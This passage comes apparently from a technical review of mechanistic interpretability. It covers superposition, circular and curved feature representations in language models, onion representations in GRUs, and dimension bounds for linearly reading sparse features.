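Lecomte and colleagues describe another cause, which they call incidental polysemanticity. Before training, a network's weights are random, so by chance one neuron may respond most strongly to two unrelated features. During training, regularisation that favours few active neurons tends to strengthen the responses a neuron already has, as does noise in the neurons. The two features can end up sharing a neuron while other neurons remain unused.

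Features can share a neuron by chance even when neurons outnumber features. If each of n features is assigned to one of N neurons at random, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is n(n − 1)/(2N). With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, about five pairs would share one, and it would take about 5,000 neurons to bring the expected number below one. Finding two features on the same neuron is therefore weak evidence that the network had too few neurons for each feature to have its own.

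The two explanations make different predictions. Accidental pairs should change when the same network is retrained from different random weights. Sharing caused by a lack of space should occur in every run, although which features share a dimension may differ. It should also become less common as the layer widens, and disappear from the best solution once every feature can have its own dimension.

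The relation between a model's loss and its width gives evidence that doesn't involve neurons. Random unit vectors in d dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/d, so doubling the width halves the variance of the interference. Accordingly, the toy model's loss falls in proportion to 1/d once every feature has a vector. Guo and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues (2025) that found this inverse relation in openly available language models. They also cite work by Sarkar and Deka (2026), who trained narrow models to imitate a larger language model. Below a critical width that followed the k log(n/k) rule, the narrow models' loss reached a floor, which Sarkar and Deka attribute to dropped features.

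The scaling results are stronger evidence for superposition than polysemantic neurons are, because the toy theory predicts a specific relation that the results could have contradicted. But they are still indirect evidence. Wider language models usually have more layers and parameters too, which makes the effect of width hard to isolate. Any source of error whose variance falls as 1/d would also produce an inverse law, whether or not the overlapping directions belong to separate features.

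## The case that some features are not single directions

The toy models give each feature one vector and one number for its value. Analogies and erasure experiments support the weak claim that trained networks represent some concepts as directions. More examples of this kind can't establish the strong claim that networks represent every concept this way, and one clear exception would refute that claim.

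In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) separate two ideas in the linear representation hypothesis: that features are directions in the activation space, and that each feature needs only one dimension. Most reported exceptions challenge only the second idea.

### Days and months on circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, let a feature's value be a point in a plane or a larger space instead of a single number. Any two ordinary features plotted together would give such a point, so Engels and colleagues also require the feature to be irreducible. A feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into independent parts, such as the latitude and longitude of a location, or into mutually exclusive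 alternatives, such as breeds of dog.

Real activations only approximate these cases, so Engels and colleagues compute two scores for a set of points in a plane. The separability index is the smallest statistical dependence between the two axes across all rotations of the plane. The mixture index is the largest share of points that lie very close to a single line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

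They searched for such features with sparse autoencoders. They grouped each autoencoder's directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results along their principal components, the directions of greatest variation. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, they noticed three with items in order around a circle, one each for days of the week, months, and years of the 20th century. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two scores. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, had circles for days and months.

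To see whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as guessing would give, so the circles alone are not enough to do the arithmetic.

They then edited the activation of the day's token in the two models that could do the task. They found a plane in which the days lay on a circle, and moved the activation's position in that plane from, say, Monday to Thursday. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions, so that only the plane carried information about the particular day. In early layers, this shifted the model's preference towards the answer for Thursday almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.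 When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended on the angle.

Moving the point in the plane that the autoencoder had found also shifted Mistral toward the new answer. At layer 8, the average score of the original answer minus that of the new answer became −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a plane fitted to the questions themselves. At layer 6, the autoencoder's plane gave −2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect (0.03). The circle is therefore less likely to be an accident of fitting a plane to a few dozen questions.

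These edits show that the model's calculation uses the day encoded in the plane, but not that the model calculates by rotating around the circle. Feucht and colleagues (2026) conclude that Llama answers questions about cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition. The circle could still supply the starting day for that addition.

### One planar feature or seven directions

Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in an important sense. If θ is the angle for a day, its contribution to the activation is

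cos θ · a + sin θ · a′

where a and a′ are two fixed vectors at right angles. This is a linear representation with two feature values, cos θ and sin θ. Olah (2024) argues that features being directions matters more to the hypothesis than their being one-dimensional. Engels and colleagues accordingly revise the superposition hypothesis instead of rejecting it. In their version, the activation is still a sparse sum, but each term may be a point in a small subspace, and the subspaces are nearly orthogonal to each other.

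The circle is also compatible with seven ordinary features, one for each day. Suppose their vectors have length one and point to the corners of a regular heptagon. When only Monday is active, the dot product with Monday's vector is 1, and the dot product with each neighbouring day's vector is cos 51.4°, or 0.62. Picking the day with the largest dot product always gives the right answer. Seven features that are never active together can therefore share two dimensions without error, which is an extreme case of superposition.

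The irreducibility test does not distinguish between these two descriptions. If the seven days had seven orthogonal directions, six sevenths of the points would have the value 0 along any one of them, so the mixture index would be high and the test would classify the days as separate alternatives. On a heptagon, at most two of the seven points lie close to any line, so the index drops to 2/7 and the same seven features look irreducible only because they share a plane.

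The descriptions differ in what they imply about points between two days. If the plane stores a continuous quantity, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should also have a meaning. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this interpretation on Llama 3.1 8B. They reproduced the shift, but it was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activations about as far. When the model predicted an hour, moving the day's activation halfway towards the next or previous day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along a direction outside the plane changed the prediction by one to two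 hours, so the model does store the time of day, but outside the plane.

Sentences that expressed uncertainty about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", also didn't fill the gaps between days on the circle. They mostly moved the activation along one day's radius towards the centre, rather than along the arc between the days.

Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the circle in equal steps at layer 2 and measured the effect at layer 28. The effect was small near each day and large between days, as one would expect of seven separate states. Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) had found smooth changes in the model's answers, but they edited a layer close to the output, where Gupta and colleagues also found a smoother response.

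These results favour the description with seven features, though not decisively. Much of the step pattern comes from the weekday tokens in the output, and it weakened but didn't vanish when Gupta and colleagues excluded them. They also note that researchers do not fully understand why activations have regions of low sensitivity. Most importantly, days of the week are discrete, so the results provide little evidence about continuous quantities such as colour.

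### How correlation produces a circle

Seven unrelated features could sit on a heptagon in any order, so the calendar order of the days of the week needs an explanation. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues derive circles from symmetries in how often words occur together. Prieto and colleagues show how the same statistics produce a circle when a network compresses many features, and why the interference can improve readings of those features.

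If a feature's probe vector equals its representation vector, its reading before any ReLU or constant is |aᵢ|²fᵢ plus interference from the other features. In the toy models with independent features, this interference is noise. If the features are instead the twelve months, their values might rise and fall together over the year as fⱼ = cos(θⱼ − φ), where θⱼ is the month's angle on a calendar circle and φ is the time of year the text is about. A negative value means that the month is rarer than usual. If the twelve vectors lie 30° apart in a plane, each with squared length 1/6, each month's reading equals fᵢ exactly. The month itself contributes only fᵢ/6, and interference from the other months contributes the remaining five sixths.

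This works because twelve values that depend only on φ contain two independent numbers, cos φ and sin φ. More generally, Prieto and colleagues show that if the features vary within a space of at most d dimensions, the best linear readout makes the interference equal to (1 − |aᵢ|²)fᵢ, which adds to the signal |aᵢ|²fᵢ to give exactly fᵢ.

The method depends on the usual correlations holding. If one month has the value 1 and the others have 0, that month is read as only 1/6. Storing the months separately would avoid this, but would need vectors of length about 1, so their squared lengths would add up to about 12 instead of 2. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, therefore favours the circle.

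Prieto and colleagues trained networks on twelve features with correlations of this kind. With fewer than six dimensions, a network with a ReLU placed the features on a circle. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in pairs of opposite directions, and the ReLU removed interference. With twelve dimensions, each feature had its own direction.

The same effect appeared with real text. The inputs recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage from Wikipedia, and the network compressed them into 1,000 numbers. The month vectors formed a circle, with "Christmas" close to "December". No two month vectors were orthogonal, but a linear readout still recovered the months with an R² of 0.98.

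A network can use correlations and remove noise at the same time, as it did for the word "Beatles". A passage containing only this word gave an R² near zero, but R² was above 0.5 in real passages, because words such as the band members' surnames raised the reading. When those words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative constant suppressed the false reading. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout recovered the 522 most frequent words with an R² of at least 0.5, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear readout.

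So a circle doesn't have to be a single two-dimensional feature, but Prieto and colleagues also show that correlation can't explain every such shape. They trained a network to determine which of two US cities lies further north or west, without ever repeating a pair, so that no two cities were correlated in the data. Its city vectors still contained a map, made up of two continuous features that the network learned because its task needed them. Linear probes recovered the coordinates of held-out cities from these vectors with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy was 98% with the full vectors, 93% with only the map's two dimensions, and 22% with those dimensions removed.

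Prieto and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether a shape matches how often its members occur together. For months it does, which supports the view that correlation explains the shape. A language model could still use the shape in its calculations, as the edits by Engels and colleagues suggest. The network Prieto and colleagues studied also compresses a list of words from a whole passage, whereas a language model builds an activation for each token and has to predict what follows.

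### Counting characters along a curve

The number of characters in a line of text is a better test than the days of the week, because it has many more values with a natural order. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in October 2025, examines how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens, not letters on a page, so it has to track how many characters it has used, estimate the width of the line, and determine whether the next word fits.

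The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six principal components account for 95% of the variation among them. A linear probe predicted the count after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, but this does not show that the count is a single direction, because a probe can do well on a curve that advances steadily in one direction while bending in others. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.985 would still leave a typical error of about five characters, enough to misjudge whether a short word fits.

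Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses these six dimensions. Deleting them greatly increased the prediction loss when the next token was a line break, but hardly affected other predictions. In a line with 42 characters, they also replaced the position along the curve with the average position for other character counts. Editing only these six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

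Representing 150 different counts along a line requires either very long vectors or very small steps between neighbouring counts. A curve can keep the counts apart with vectors of about equal length.

A curve also makes it easier to compare two counts. Attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens, compare vectors by applying linear maps and taking dot products. If the model represented the character count i and the line width w as single numbers, the dot product would be proportional to i times w, which does not peak when the two are close. If it represents them as angles on matching circles, a head can rotate one circle by a small angle δ. The dot product is then cos(θ_w − θ_i − δ), which is highest when i is slightly below w.

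Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do something similar with the real curves. Before the heads applied their linear maps, the vectors for matching counts and widths had a cosine of at most about 0.25. Afterward, the cosine was close to 1 when the count was slightly below the width. Several heads used different offsets, which together gave the model a finer estimate of the remaining space.

The shape of the curve also resembles superposition. Ideally, each count's vector would be similar to those of its neighbours and orthogonal to all the others, but this takes far more than six dimensions. With only a few dimensions, the vectors for some distant counts overlap negatively, and those for counts even further apart overlap positively. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in the model, in a compressed set of ideal vectors, and in a simulation of points that attract their neighbours and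 repel the rest. They regard a continuous curve and a family of overlapping features as two descriptions of the same object.

### How a dictionary cuts up a curve

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the curve because a dictionary of single directions had split it among ten latents, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. About two were active at a time, and the ranges widened as the count increased. Together, the ten directions reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks near each direction.

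A circle shows why a dictionary uses so many pieces. Suppose a feature moves evenly around a circle of radius one, and only one latent may be active at a time. With m evenly spaced directions, the nearest one is never more than 180°/m away. The average share of the squared length that it fails to reproduce is about

(π/m)²/3

If only one latent can be active at a time, reconstructing a circle with 1% left unexplained takes 18 latents, and with 0.1% left unexplained about 57. If two can be active together, three directions 120° apart reproduce the whole circle exactly. Training a sparse autoencoder penalises active latents, so it can favour many local directions over a few that span the plane. Shi and colleagues cite Bhalla and colleagues (2026), who tested five types of dictionary on Llama 3.1 8B. In that test, the number of latents levelled off only far above the number of dimensions each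 curve occupied.

The number of latents is an unreliable count of a network's features. The ten latents for character count describe one quantity in six dimensions. Seven latents could perfectly reproduce seven separate weekdays or roughly describe a continuous circle, so finding seven latents wouldn't show which the network stores.

### Position stored as size

Circles and curves still lie in subspaces that researchers can find and edit with linear maps. Csordás and colleagues found a more serious exception in gated recurrent units (GRUs), recurrent networks that use learned gates to control how much each step changes their memory. The networks had to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them. They did so with 95% accuracy at the smallest size and 100% at the larger ones.

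A network could solve this task by storing each position in its own subspace. The small GRUs instead used the same direction for a token at every position, and made its vector shorter for later positions. Writing e(t) for the vector of token t, the memory after three tokens is roughly

h = s₁e(t₁) + s₂e(t₂) + s₃e(t₃), with s₁ much larger than s₂, and s₂ much larger than s₃

To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the token with the largest contribution, subtracts that contribution, and continues with what is left. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation.

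Storing the digits 3, 1 and 4 as the number 0.314 works in a similar way. Multiplying the number by a constant cannot give its second digit, because 0.19 and 0.20 are almost equal but their second digits are 9 and 0. One has to read the first digit and remove it before reading the next.

Csordás and colleagues tested three explanations by editing the memory so that the network would repeat a different token. The table shows how often each kind of edit produced exactly the intended sequence.

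| Numbers in memory | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair of neighbouring tokens | Token vectors scaled by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The scaled edit also works on large networks that have a separate subspace for each position, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network uses an onion representation. The case is much stronger for the smallest networks, where both linear edits failed. Probes designed to read all the tokens at once also failed on networks with 64 numbers, even when the probes were nonlinear, while probes that removed one token before reading the next succeeded.

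An idealised onion representation is still a sum of fixed vectors, but its features don't each have their own direction from which they can be read separately. The feature "token t is in position j" adds the vector sⱼe(t), so the vectors for the same token in different positions are parallel. The 270 features therefore have only 30 directions, and a linear probe can't tell the positions apart.

This refutes the strong claim for neural networks in general, but it is weak evidence about large language models. A network can only read the tokens in an onion representation in a fixed order, which suits a repetition task but few others. Lack of space can't fully explain why the GRUs learned this representation, because GRUs of the same size learned linear subspaces when they didn't receive their previous outputs as inputs. Csordás and colleagues think transformers, the type of network behind most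 language models, might learn similar representations, but they didn't test this.

### A part that is not sparse

Even if every feature had a direction, an activation might contain something that no short list of features describes. As Shi and colleagues report, a study that Engels led in 2025 adds a term to the usual sum:

h = a sparse sum of feature vectors + g

The dense component g does not lie in any low-dimensional subspace. Describing it would take many directions on each input, so a dictionary that allows only a few active latents would leave much of it out.

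The main evidence is that larger dictionaries stop helping at a predictable rate. For one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, the study fitted the unexplained share of the variation as

0.186 + 2.708 m^(−0.317)

where m is the number of latents. The formula gives 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million, but never less than 18.6%. Gao and colleagues (2025) also needed a constant term to fit their results. They compared GPT-2's activations with random noise of the same dimension, and found that larger dictionaries helped much less with the noise. If activations contain a component similar to noise, the error should therefore level off.

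The constant is extrapolated to dictionaries larger than any that were trained, and other causes could produce a similar curve. A dictionary may miss rare features, underestimate the values of those it finds, or need more latents to approximate a curved feature. In Engels et al.'s study, a linear map could predict part of the error from the activation, and this part shrank as dictionaries grew, as we would expect if some of the error came from sparse features that the smaller dictionaries hadn't learned.

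A dense component could be a sum of many directions, so it would be compatible with the claim that features are directions, but it would limit how much sparsity can explain. The character count is a small example of dense information, since the model tracks it at nearly every token of a wrapped text. Gurnee and colleagues point out that constantly active information like this is less suited to sharing its dimensions with other features.

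### Directions that change with context

A feature's direction might also work in one context and fail in another. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes this for directions that separate factual from non-factual statements. A statement that began a conversation on the factual side could end it on the non-factual side, and vice versa. Information relevant to the conversation shifted, while generic information mostly stayed where it was.

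This is a serious problem for anyone who monitors a model with a fixed probe, but the direction itself may not have changed. It might represent "true in this conversation" rather than "true in the world", in which case only the feature's value has changed. The readings for generic information stayed stable, which fits this explanation, because a direction that had reversed its meaning should have reversed those readings too.

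The weekday vectors show a milder effect of context. When Gupta and colleagues placed all seven days after the same piece of web text, the text shifted the seven activations together and mostly preserved their arrangement. Across different texts, activations for the same day were spread over 0.65 times the circle's radius. Subtracting the average of the seven activations for each text reduced the spread to 0.23. A probe with a fixed threshold could therefore misread the day even though the directions from one day to another had hardly changed.

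## How many dimensions it takes to read features whose directions are known

Even where the linear picture holds exactly, a network could pack features so densely that nobody can read them. Suppose the activation is the sum h = f₁a₁ + … + fₙaₙ, and a reader knows all n representation vectors but not the feature values. The number of dimensions d needed to recover those values depends on the type of readout, whether it has to work for every input, and how we measure success.

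This section compares the results using an example with a million features, each with a value between −1 and 1, and at most 20 active at once. The error can be at most ½, which is just small enough to distinguish a feature with value 1 from an absent one. Where the directions are random, the chance of failure can be at most 1%. All logarithms are natural unless stated otherwise.

### Recovering a sparse list from a few numbers

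The sum gives d equations for n unknown values, so when n is greater than d, infinitely many lists of values fit the same activation. Compressed sensing chooses among them using the fact that at most k values are nonzero.

Needell (2009) explains in *Topics in Compressed Sensing* that 2k numbers are enough in principle. If two different k-sparse lists produced the same activation, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries and would produce the zero activation. Suitable feature directions rule this out, so 40 numbers could determine which 20 of a million features are active and what their values are. But finding the answer this way means searching through sets of 20 features, of which there are about 4 × 10¹⁰¹.

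The figure of 40 also assumes unlimited precision. Specifying one of those sets takes about 338 bits. If each coordinate has only 16 distinguishable levels, it carries four bits, so any readout needs at least 85 dimensions, by a counting argument from Shi and colleagues.

A practical method is to choose, from all the lists that fit the activation, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. This sum is the ℓ1 norm, and the method is called ℓ1 minimisation or basis pursuit. The problem is a linear program, so standard software can solve it.

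The three directions at 120° show why ℓ1 minimisation favours sparse lists. They sum to zero, so adding the same number t to all three feature values leaves the activation unchanged. If the true values are (1, 0, 0), the lists that give the same activation are (1 + t, t, t). Their sum of absolute values is 1 at t = 0 and larger for every other t, so ℓ1 minimisation returns the true list.

Minimising the sum of squares instead gives t = −⅓ and the list (⅔, −⅓, −⅓), so every feature seems active. Needell explains the difference geometrically. The lists with a given sum of squares form a sphere, while those with a given sum of absolute values form an octahedron. The octahedron's corners lie on the axes, where only one value is nonzero. As the octahedron grows, it often first touches the line of candidate lists at a corner.

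With two active features, ℓ1 minimisation can fail. The absolute values in the true list, (1, 1, 0), sum to 2, but (0, 0, −1) fits the same activation and its absolute values sum to 1. If the reader knows that the values can't be negative, ℓ1 minimisation recovers the true list.

More generally, let v be any nonzero change to the feature values that leaves the activation the same. Adding v to the true list can lower the sum of absolute values only at the active features, and by at most the total size of v's entries there. At every other feature, it raises the sum by the full size of v's entry. So ℓ1 minimisation recovers every k-sparse list if, in every such v, any k entries make up less than half of the total size. In the triangle, all three entries of v are equal, so the condition holds for k = 1, since one entry is a third of the total, but fails for k = 2, since two entries are two thirds.

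### The restricted isometry property

To meet this condition, changes that leave the activation the same must be spread over many features. The restricted isometry property guarantees this. It holds for r features with constant δ if

(1 − δ)|v| ≤ |v₁a₁ + … + vₙaₙ| ≤ (1 + δ)|v|

for every list v with at most r nonzero entries, where |v| is the ordinary length of v. Any r of the directions then behave almost as if they were orthogonal. A change to only a few features must produce an activation of about the same length as the change, so it can't go unnoticed. Candès and Tao proved that if the property holds for 3k features with δ = 0.2, ℓ1 minimisation recovers every k-sparse list exactly.

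Large angles between pairs of directions aren't enough. In the triangle, the directions are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be, but they still sum to zero.

Random directions have the property with high probability once d exceeds a constant times k log(n/k). For one fixed set of r features, the chance that random directions violate the inequality falls exponentially with d. There are at most (2.72n/r)ʳ such sets, so d has to be large enough that this chance multiplied by the number of sets is still small. The required d therefore grows with the logarithm of that number, which is about r log(n/r) + r, and this gives the k log(n/k) term. In the example, k log(n/k) is about 216, which must still be multiplied by the constant.

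Needell notes that it is quite difficult to check whether a given set of directions has the property. A result about random directions therefore doesn't automatically carry over to a trained network, even if all the network's directions are known.

The guarantee still holds, with bounded error, under less ideal conditions. If the activation contains noise, the length of the error in the recovered list is at most proportional to the length of the noise. If the list is only approximately sparse, the bound gains a second term, proportional to the total size of the values outside the k largest, divided by √k. A dense component like the one in the 2025 study led by Engels could act as noise and limit how accurately the list can be recovered.

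Orthogonal matching pursuit is a faster method. It takes the dot product of the activation with every direction and selects the feature with the largest result. It then refits the values of all the features selected so far, subtracts their contribution from the activation, and repeats with the remainder. The small GRUs in the previous section read their onion representations in a similar way. Needell reports a weaker guarantee for orthogonal matching pursuit. With random directions, it recovers any one fixed sparse list with high probability, but the guarantee doesn't cover all sparse lists at once.

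### One fixed probe for each feature

A single layer of a network can't solve a linear program, because each of its neurons only takes the dot product of h with a fixed weight vector, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function. Garg and colleagues therefore require linear accessibility, which means that each feature has one fixed probe vector whose dot product with h must give the feature's value to within ε, for every k-sparse list of feature values between −1 and 1.

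The short proof of their upper bound assigns each feature one of the random-sign vectors from the first section and uses the same vector as its probe. Each reading is then the feature's exact value plus interference from the other features. The interference is at most k times the largest overlap, so the error stays below ε if every overlap is below ε/k.

The chance of an overlap larger than μ is below n²e^(−dμ²/2), as before. Setting μ = ε/k and limiting this chance to η gives

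d = (2k²/ε²)(2 log n + log(1/η))

The required number of dimensions therefore grows as k² log n. The k² appears because overlaps must shrink as 1/k, while random overlaps shrink only as 1/√d. In the example, the largest permitted overlap is 0.025, and the formula gives 3,200 × (27.63 + 4.61), or about 103,000 dimensions.

That many dimensions are enough, but carefully chosen directions need far fewer. Two orthonormal bases of a d-dimensional space are mutually unbiased if the inner product of any vector in one with any vector in the other has absolute value 1/√d. According to *Association schemes related to universally optimal configurations* (2008), a real space can contain at most d/2 + 1 such bases, and constructions reach this limit for certain powers of 2.

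One of those powers is 4,096, and a space with that many dimensions has 2,049 mutually unbiased bases. Together the bases contain about 8.4 million directions, no two of which overlap by more than 1/64. Twenty active features then cause an error of at most 20/64, or about 0.31. So 4,096 dimensions are enough to read every input in the example, and would be enough even with eight times as many features.

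No set of 8.4 million directions in this space can have a smaller maximum overlap. *The core of a Grassmannian frame* (2022) explains that mutually unbiased bases reach the orthoplex bound, which is a minimum of 1/√d for the maximum overlap in a set this large. For a smaller set of n directions in d dimensions, the Welch bound puts the maximum overlap at √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))) or more. A million directions with overlaps of at most 0.025 therefore need at least about 1,600 dimensions.

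Trained networks may be far from such arrangements. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, measured the cosines between token embeddings in dozens of open language models. He used the average cosine plus two standard deviations as a rough boundary between incidental and meaningful similarity. This boundary was about 0.09 or less in most models with nearly orthogonal embeddings. Even if no pair exceeded 0.09, the argument from pairwise overlaps would guarantee an error below ½ for only five active features. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions would give about 0.03 by the same measure. Token embeddings are only a stand-in for feature directions, but these figures give little reason to expect a network to meet the 0.025 limit.

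### Why every linear readout pays for k²

The upper bound uses the same vector to represent and to read a feature. Garg and colleagues prove that using separate probe vectors can't reduce the number of dimensions needed by much, even though it removed the interference entirely in the cat and happy example. A linear readout that works on every input needs at least a constant times (k²/log k) log(n/k) dimensions, whatever vectors it uses.

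The proof collects the dot products bᵢ · aⱼ in an n × n matrix M. Each diagonal entry is the signal a feature contributes to its own reading, so it must lie within ε of 1. The off-diagonal entry in row i and column j is the amount by which feature j interferes with the reading of feature i. Because all the vectors have d coordinates, the rank of M (its number of linearly independent rows) is at most d.

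An off-diagonal entry is large if its absolute value exceeds ε/k. Row i cannot contain 2k large entries, because k of them would have the same sign. An input with only those k features active, each at value 1, would then give feature i a reading larger than ε in absolute value, even though feature i is absent. The rest of the proof shows that if d is too small, some row must contain 2k large entries.

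A table with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere can't have a very low rank. The square of the sum of its diagonal entries is at most its rank times the sum of all its squared entries. For an r × r table whose other entries are at most μ in size, the rank is therefore at least 1/(μ² + 1/r). Garg and colleagues use a stronger theorem by Alon, which gives a lower bound of a constant times log r/(μ² log(1/μ)). With μ close to ε/k, if d is too small, every group of r features therefore contains a pair with a large entry.

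Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, implies that many of these large entries fall in the same row. Draw a point for each feature, and connect two points if either feature has a large entry in the other's row. Every group of r points then contains a connection, so by Turán's theorem the graph has at least n²/(2r) − n/2 connections, and some row has at least n/(2r) − ½ large entries. Choosing r = n/(4k + 1) makes this last bound exactly 2k, which contradicts the previous step. So d can't be that small, and substituting r and μ into Alon's theorem gives the lower bound.

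In the example, r is about 12,350. Even the simpler rank inequality, after allowing for diagonal entries as low as ½, shows that a linear readout needs at least about 390 dimensions. The smallest number that works on every input is therefore between about 390 and 4,096.

### Adding a bias and an activation function

A neuron also adds a bias and applies an activation function, but in the worst case these don't remove the interference. To see why, suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, and a neuron should give a positive output exactly when feature i is active.

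An increasing activation function can't change the order of two scores, and the bias can only move the threshold. So every input with feature i must have a higher dot product with bᵢ than every input without it. An empty input has a dot product of 0, so feature i alone must have a positive one, and we can rescale bᵢ to make it 1.

Suppose that 2k other features overlap with bᵢ by more than 1/(k − 1) in size. At least k − 1 of these overlaps have the same sign. If they are positive, an input containing just those k − 1 features scores above 1, which is higher than an input containing feature i alone. If they are negative, adding those features to feature i brings the score below 0, the score of an empty input. In either case, no threshold classifies all these inputs correctly. The arguments about rank and graphs show that with too few dimensions some feature must have this many large overlaps,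 so the lower bound keeps the same form.

This is consistent with the success of ReLUs in the toy models, because the loss there is an average, and rare failures add little to it.

A readout can avoid the k² bound only if its estimate of one feature affects its estimate of another, as in ℓ1 minimisation and matching pursuit. Vompa cites a proof by Liu and colleagues (2025) that transformers with suitable weights can implement iterative recovery algorithms, but the proof does not show that language models learn such weights.

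### What a typical input needs

An input makes a linear readout fail only if the directions of its active features all push the same reading the same way. Vompa studies what happens when nobody can choose inputs to do this. He fixes the active features and their values first, then draws the directions at random.

Each overlap then has mean 0 and variance 1/d. The k overlaps that affect a given reading are independent, so the variance of the interference is at most k/d. Because errors with random signs partly cancel, their total grows in proportion to √k instead of k, so the required number of dimensions grows in proportion to k instead of k².

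Vompa shows that the chance of an error of ε or more in one feature's reading is at most 2e^(−dε²/(2k)). Adding up this chance for all n features and setting the total to η gives, without noise,

d = (2k/ε²) log(2n/η)

In the example, this is 160 × 19.11, or about 3,060 dimensions. Treating the interference as normally distributed lowers the figure to about 2,630, so the formula doesn't overestimate by much. Vompa also simulated systems with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, and found that a normal approximation predicted the failure rate closely when failures were rare.

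The same reasoning explains the second factor of k in the worst case. Covering every input requires adding up the chances of failure over all sets of 20 active features and all combinations of signs. The logarithm of the number of these cases is about 248, compared with 14 for the number of features, and it grows roughly in proportion to k log(n/k). Covering them all takes about 42,600 dimensions. The proof through pairwise overlaps gives 103,000, more than twice what random directions need, because it assumes that all 20 overlaps reach the maximum at once.

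With random directions, d can't be much smaller than 42,600. For any feature, the 20 largest of its million overlaps with other features have an average size of about 4.5/√d. If those 20 features are active, with signs that make their overlaps add up, the error in reading the original feature exceeds ½ unless d is at least about 32,000.

| What the linear readout must handle | Directions | Dimensions in the example |
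|---|---|---|
| A typical input | Random | 3,060 are enough |
| Every input, proved from pairwise overlaps | Random | 103,000 are enough |
| Every input, proved by counting inputs | Random | 42,600 are enough, about 32,000 are necessary |
| Every input | Mutually unbiased bases | 4,096 are enough |
| Every input | Any | At least 390 are necessary |

In this example, most of the gap between the dimensions needed for typical and worst-case inputs comes from choosing the directions at random, because well-chosen directions work for every input with only a third more dimensions than Vompa's bound. The gap is larger when more features are active. With 100 active features, a typical input needs about 15,300 dimensions by Vompa's formula, while any guarantee based on pairwise overlaps requires at least 38,000.

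A network's directions are fixed after training, so it either can or can't read a given combination of features. A failure chance of 1% therefore doesn't mean that a particular network will read each combination correctly 99% of the time. If two features often occur together and their directions overlap badly, the same mistake will recur. But training is affected by which features occur together, so it may move their directions apart or make the interference helpful, as in the networks that Prieto and colleagues studied. It is therefore questionable to assume that the directions are independent of which features are active, and real networks could do better or worse than the formula predicts.

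If half of the permitted error is set aside for noise, the interference has to be half as large, which takes four times as many dimensions as without noise, or about 12,200 in the example.

*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) analyses another kind of error, caused by imperfect probes. If a network's probe differs from the ideal one by a vector v, its reading of an embedding h changes by v · h, which can be as large as the length of v times the length of h. If h is the sum of 20 orthogonal feature vectors of length one, its length is about 4.5, but if the vectors are nearly parallel, its length is almost 20. A network with slightly wrong probes is therefore most likely to misread inputs whose active features have similar directions.

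### Why a readout can detect features with an R² near zero

With 3,060 dimensions, a linear readout of a typical input in the example will almost certainly come within ½ of every feature's value. Yet if the features are independent and have equal variance, the best linear readout has an average R² of only 0.3%.

The low R² follows from the rank of M. A linear readout turns the true list f into Mf, plus a constant. Its total squared error, in units of one feature's variance, is the sum of the squared entries of M − I, where I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Since M has rank at most d, this sum is at least n − d. The average R² is therefore at most d/n, and Shi and colleagues show that the best readout attains this value if the directions span the space. This limit doesn't depend on sparsity. It is ½ for two features in one dimension, as found in the first section,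 and 0.3% for a million features in 3,060 dimensions.

Readings can still be accurate. If 20 features chosen at random have the value 1 and all the others are 0, the standard deviation of the interference is √(20/3,060), or about 0.08. The dot product is therefore about 1 for an active feature and about 0 for an inactive one, give or take 0.08 in both cases.

Each of these errors is small, but there are a million of them, and their squares add up to about 6,500. Estimating 0 for every feature would give a total squared error of 20. The raw dot products therefore have an R² of about −326, even though it is easy to tell from them which features are active.

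The best linear readout reduces the error on inactive features by shrinking all its estimates. For evenly spread directions, it multiplies every dot product by d/n, so its estimate for an active feature is about 0.003. The same thing happened in the triangle, where d/n is ⅔ and minimising the sum of squares gave ⅔ for a feature whose value was 1.

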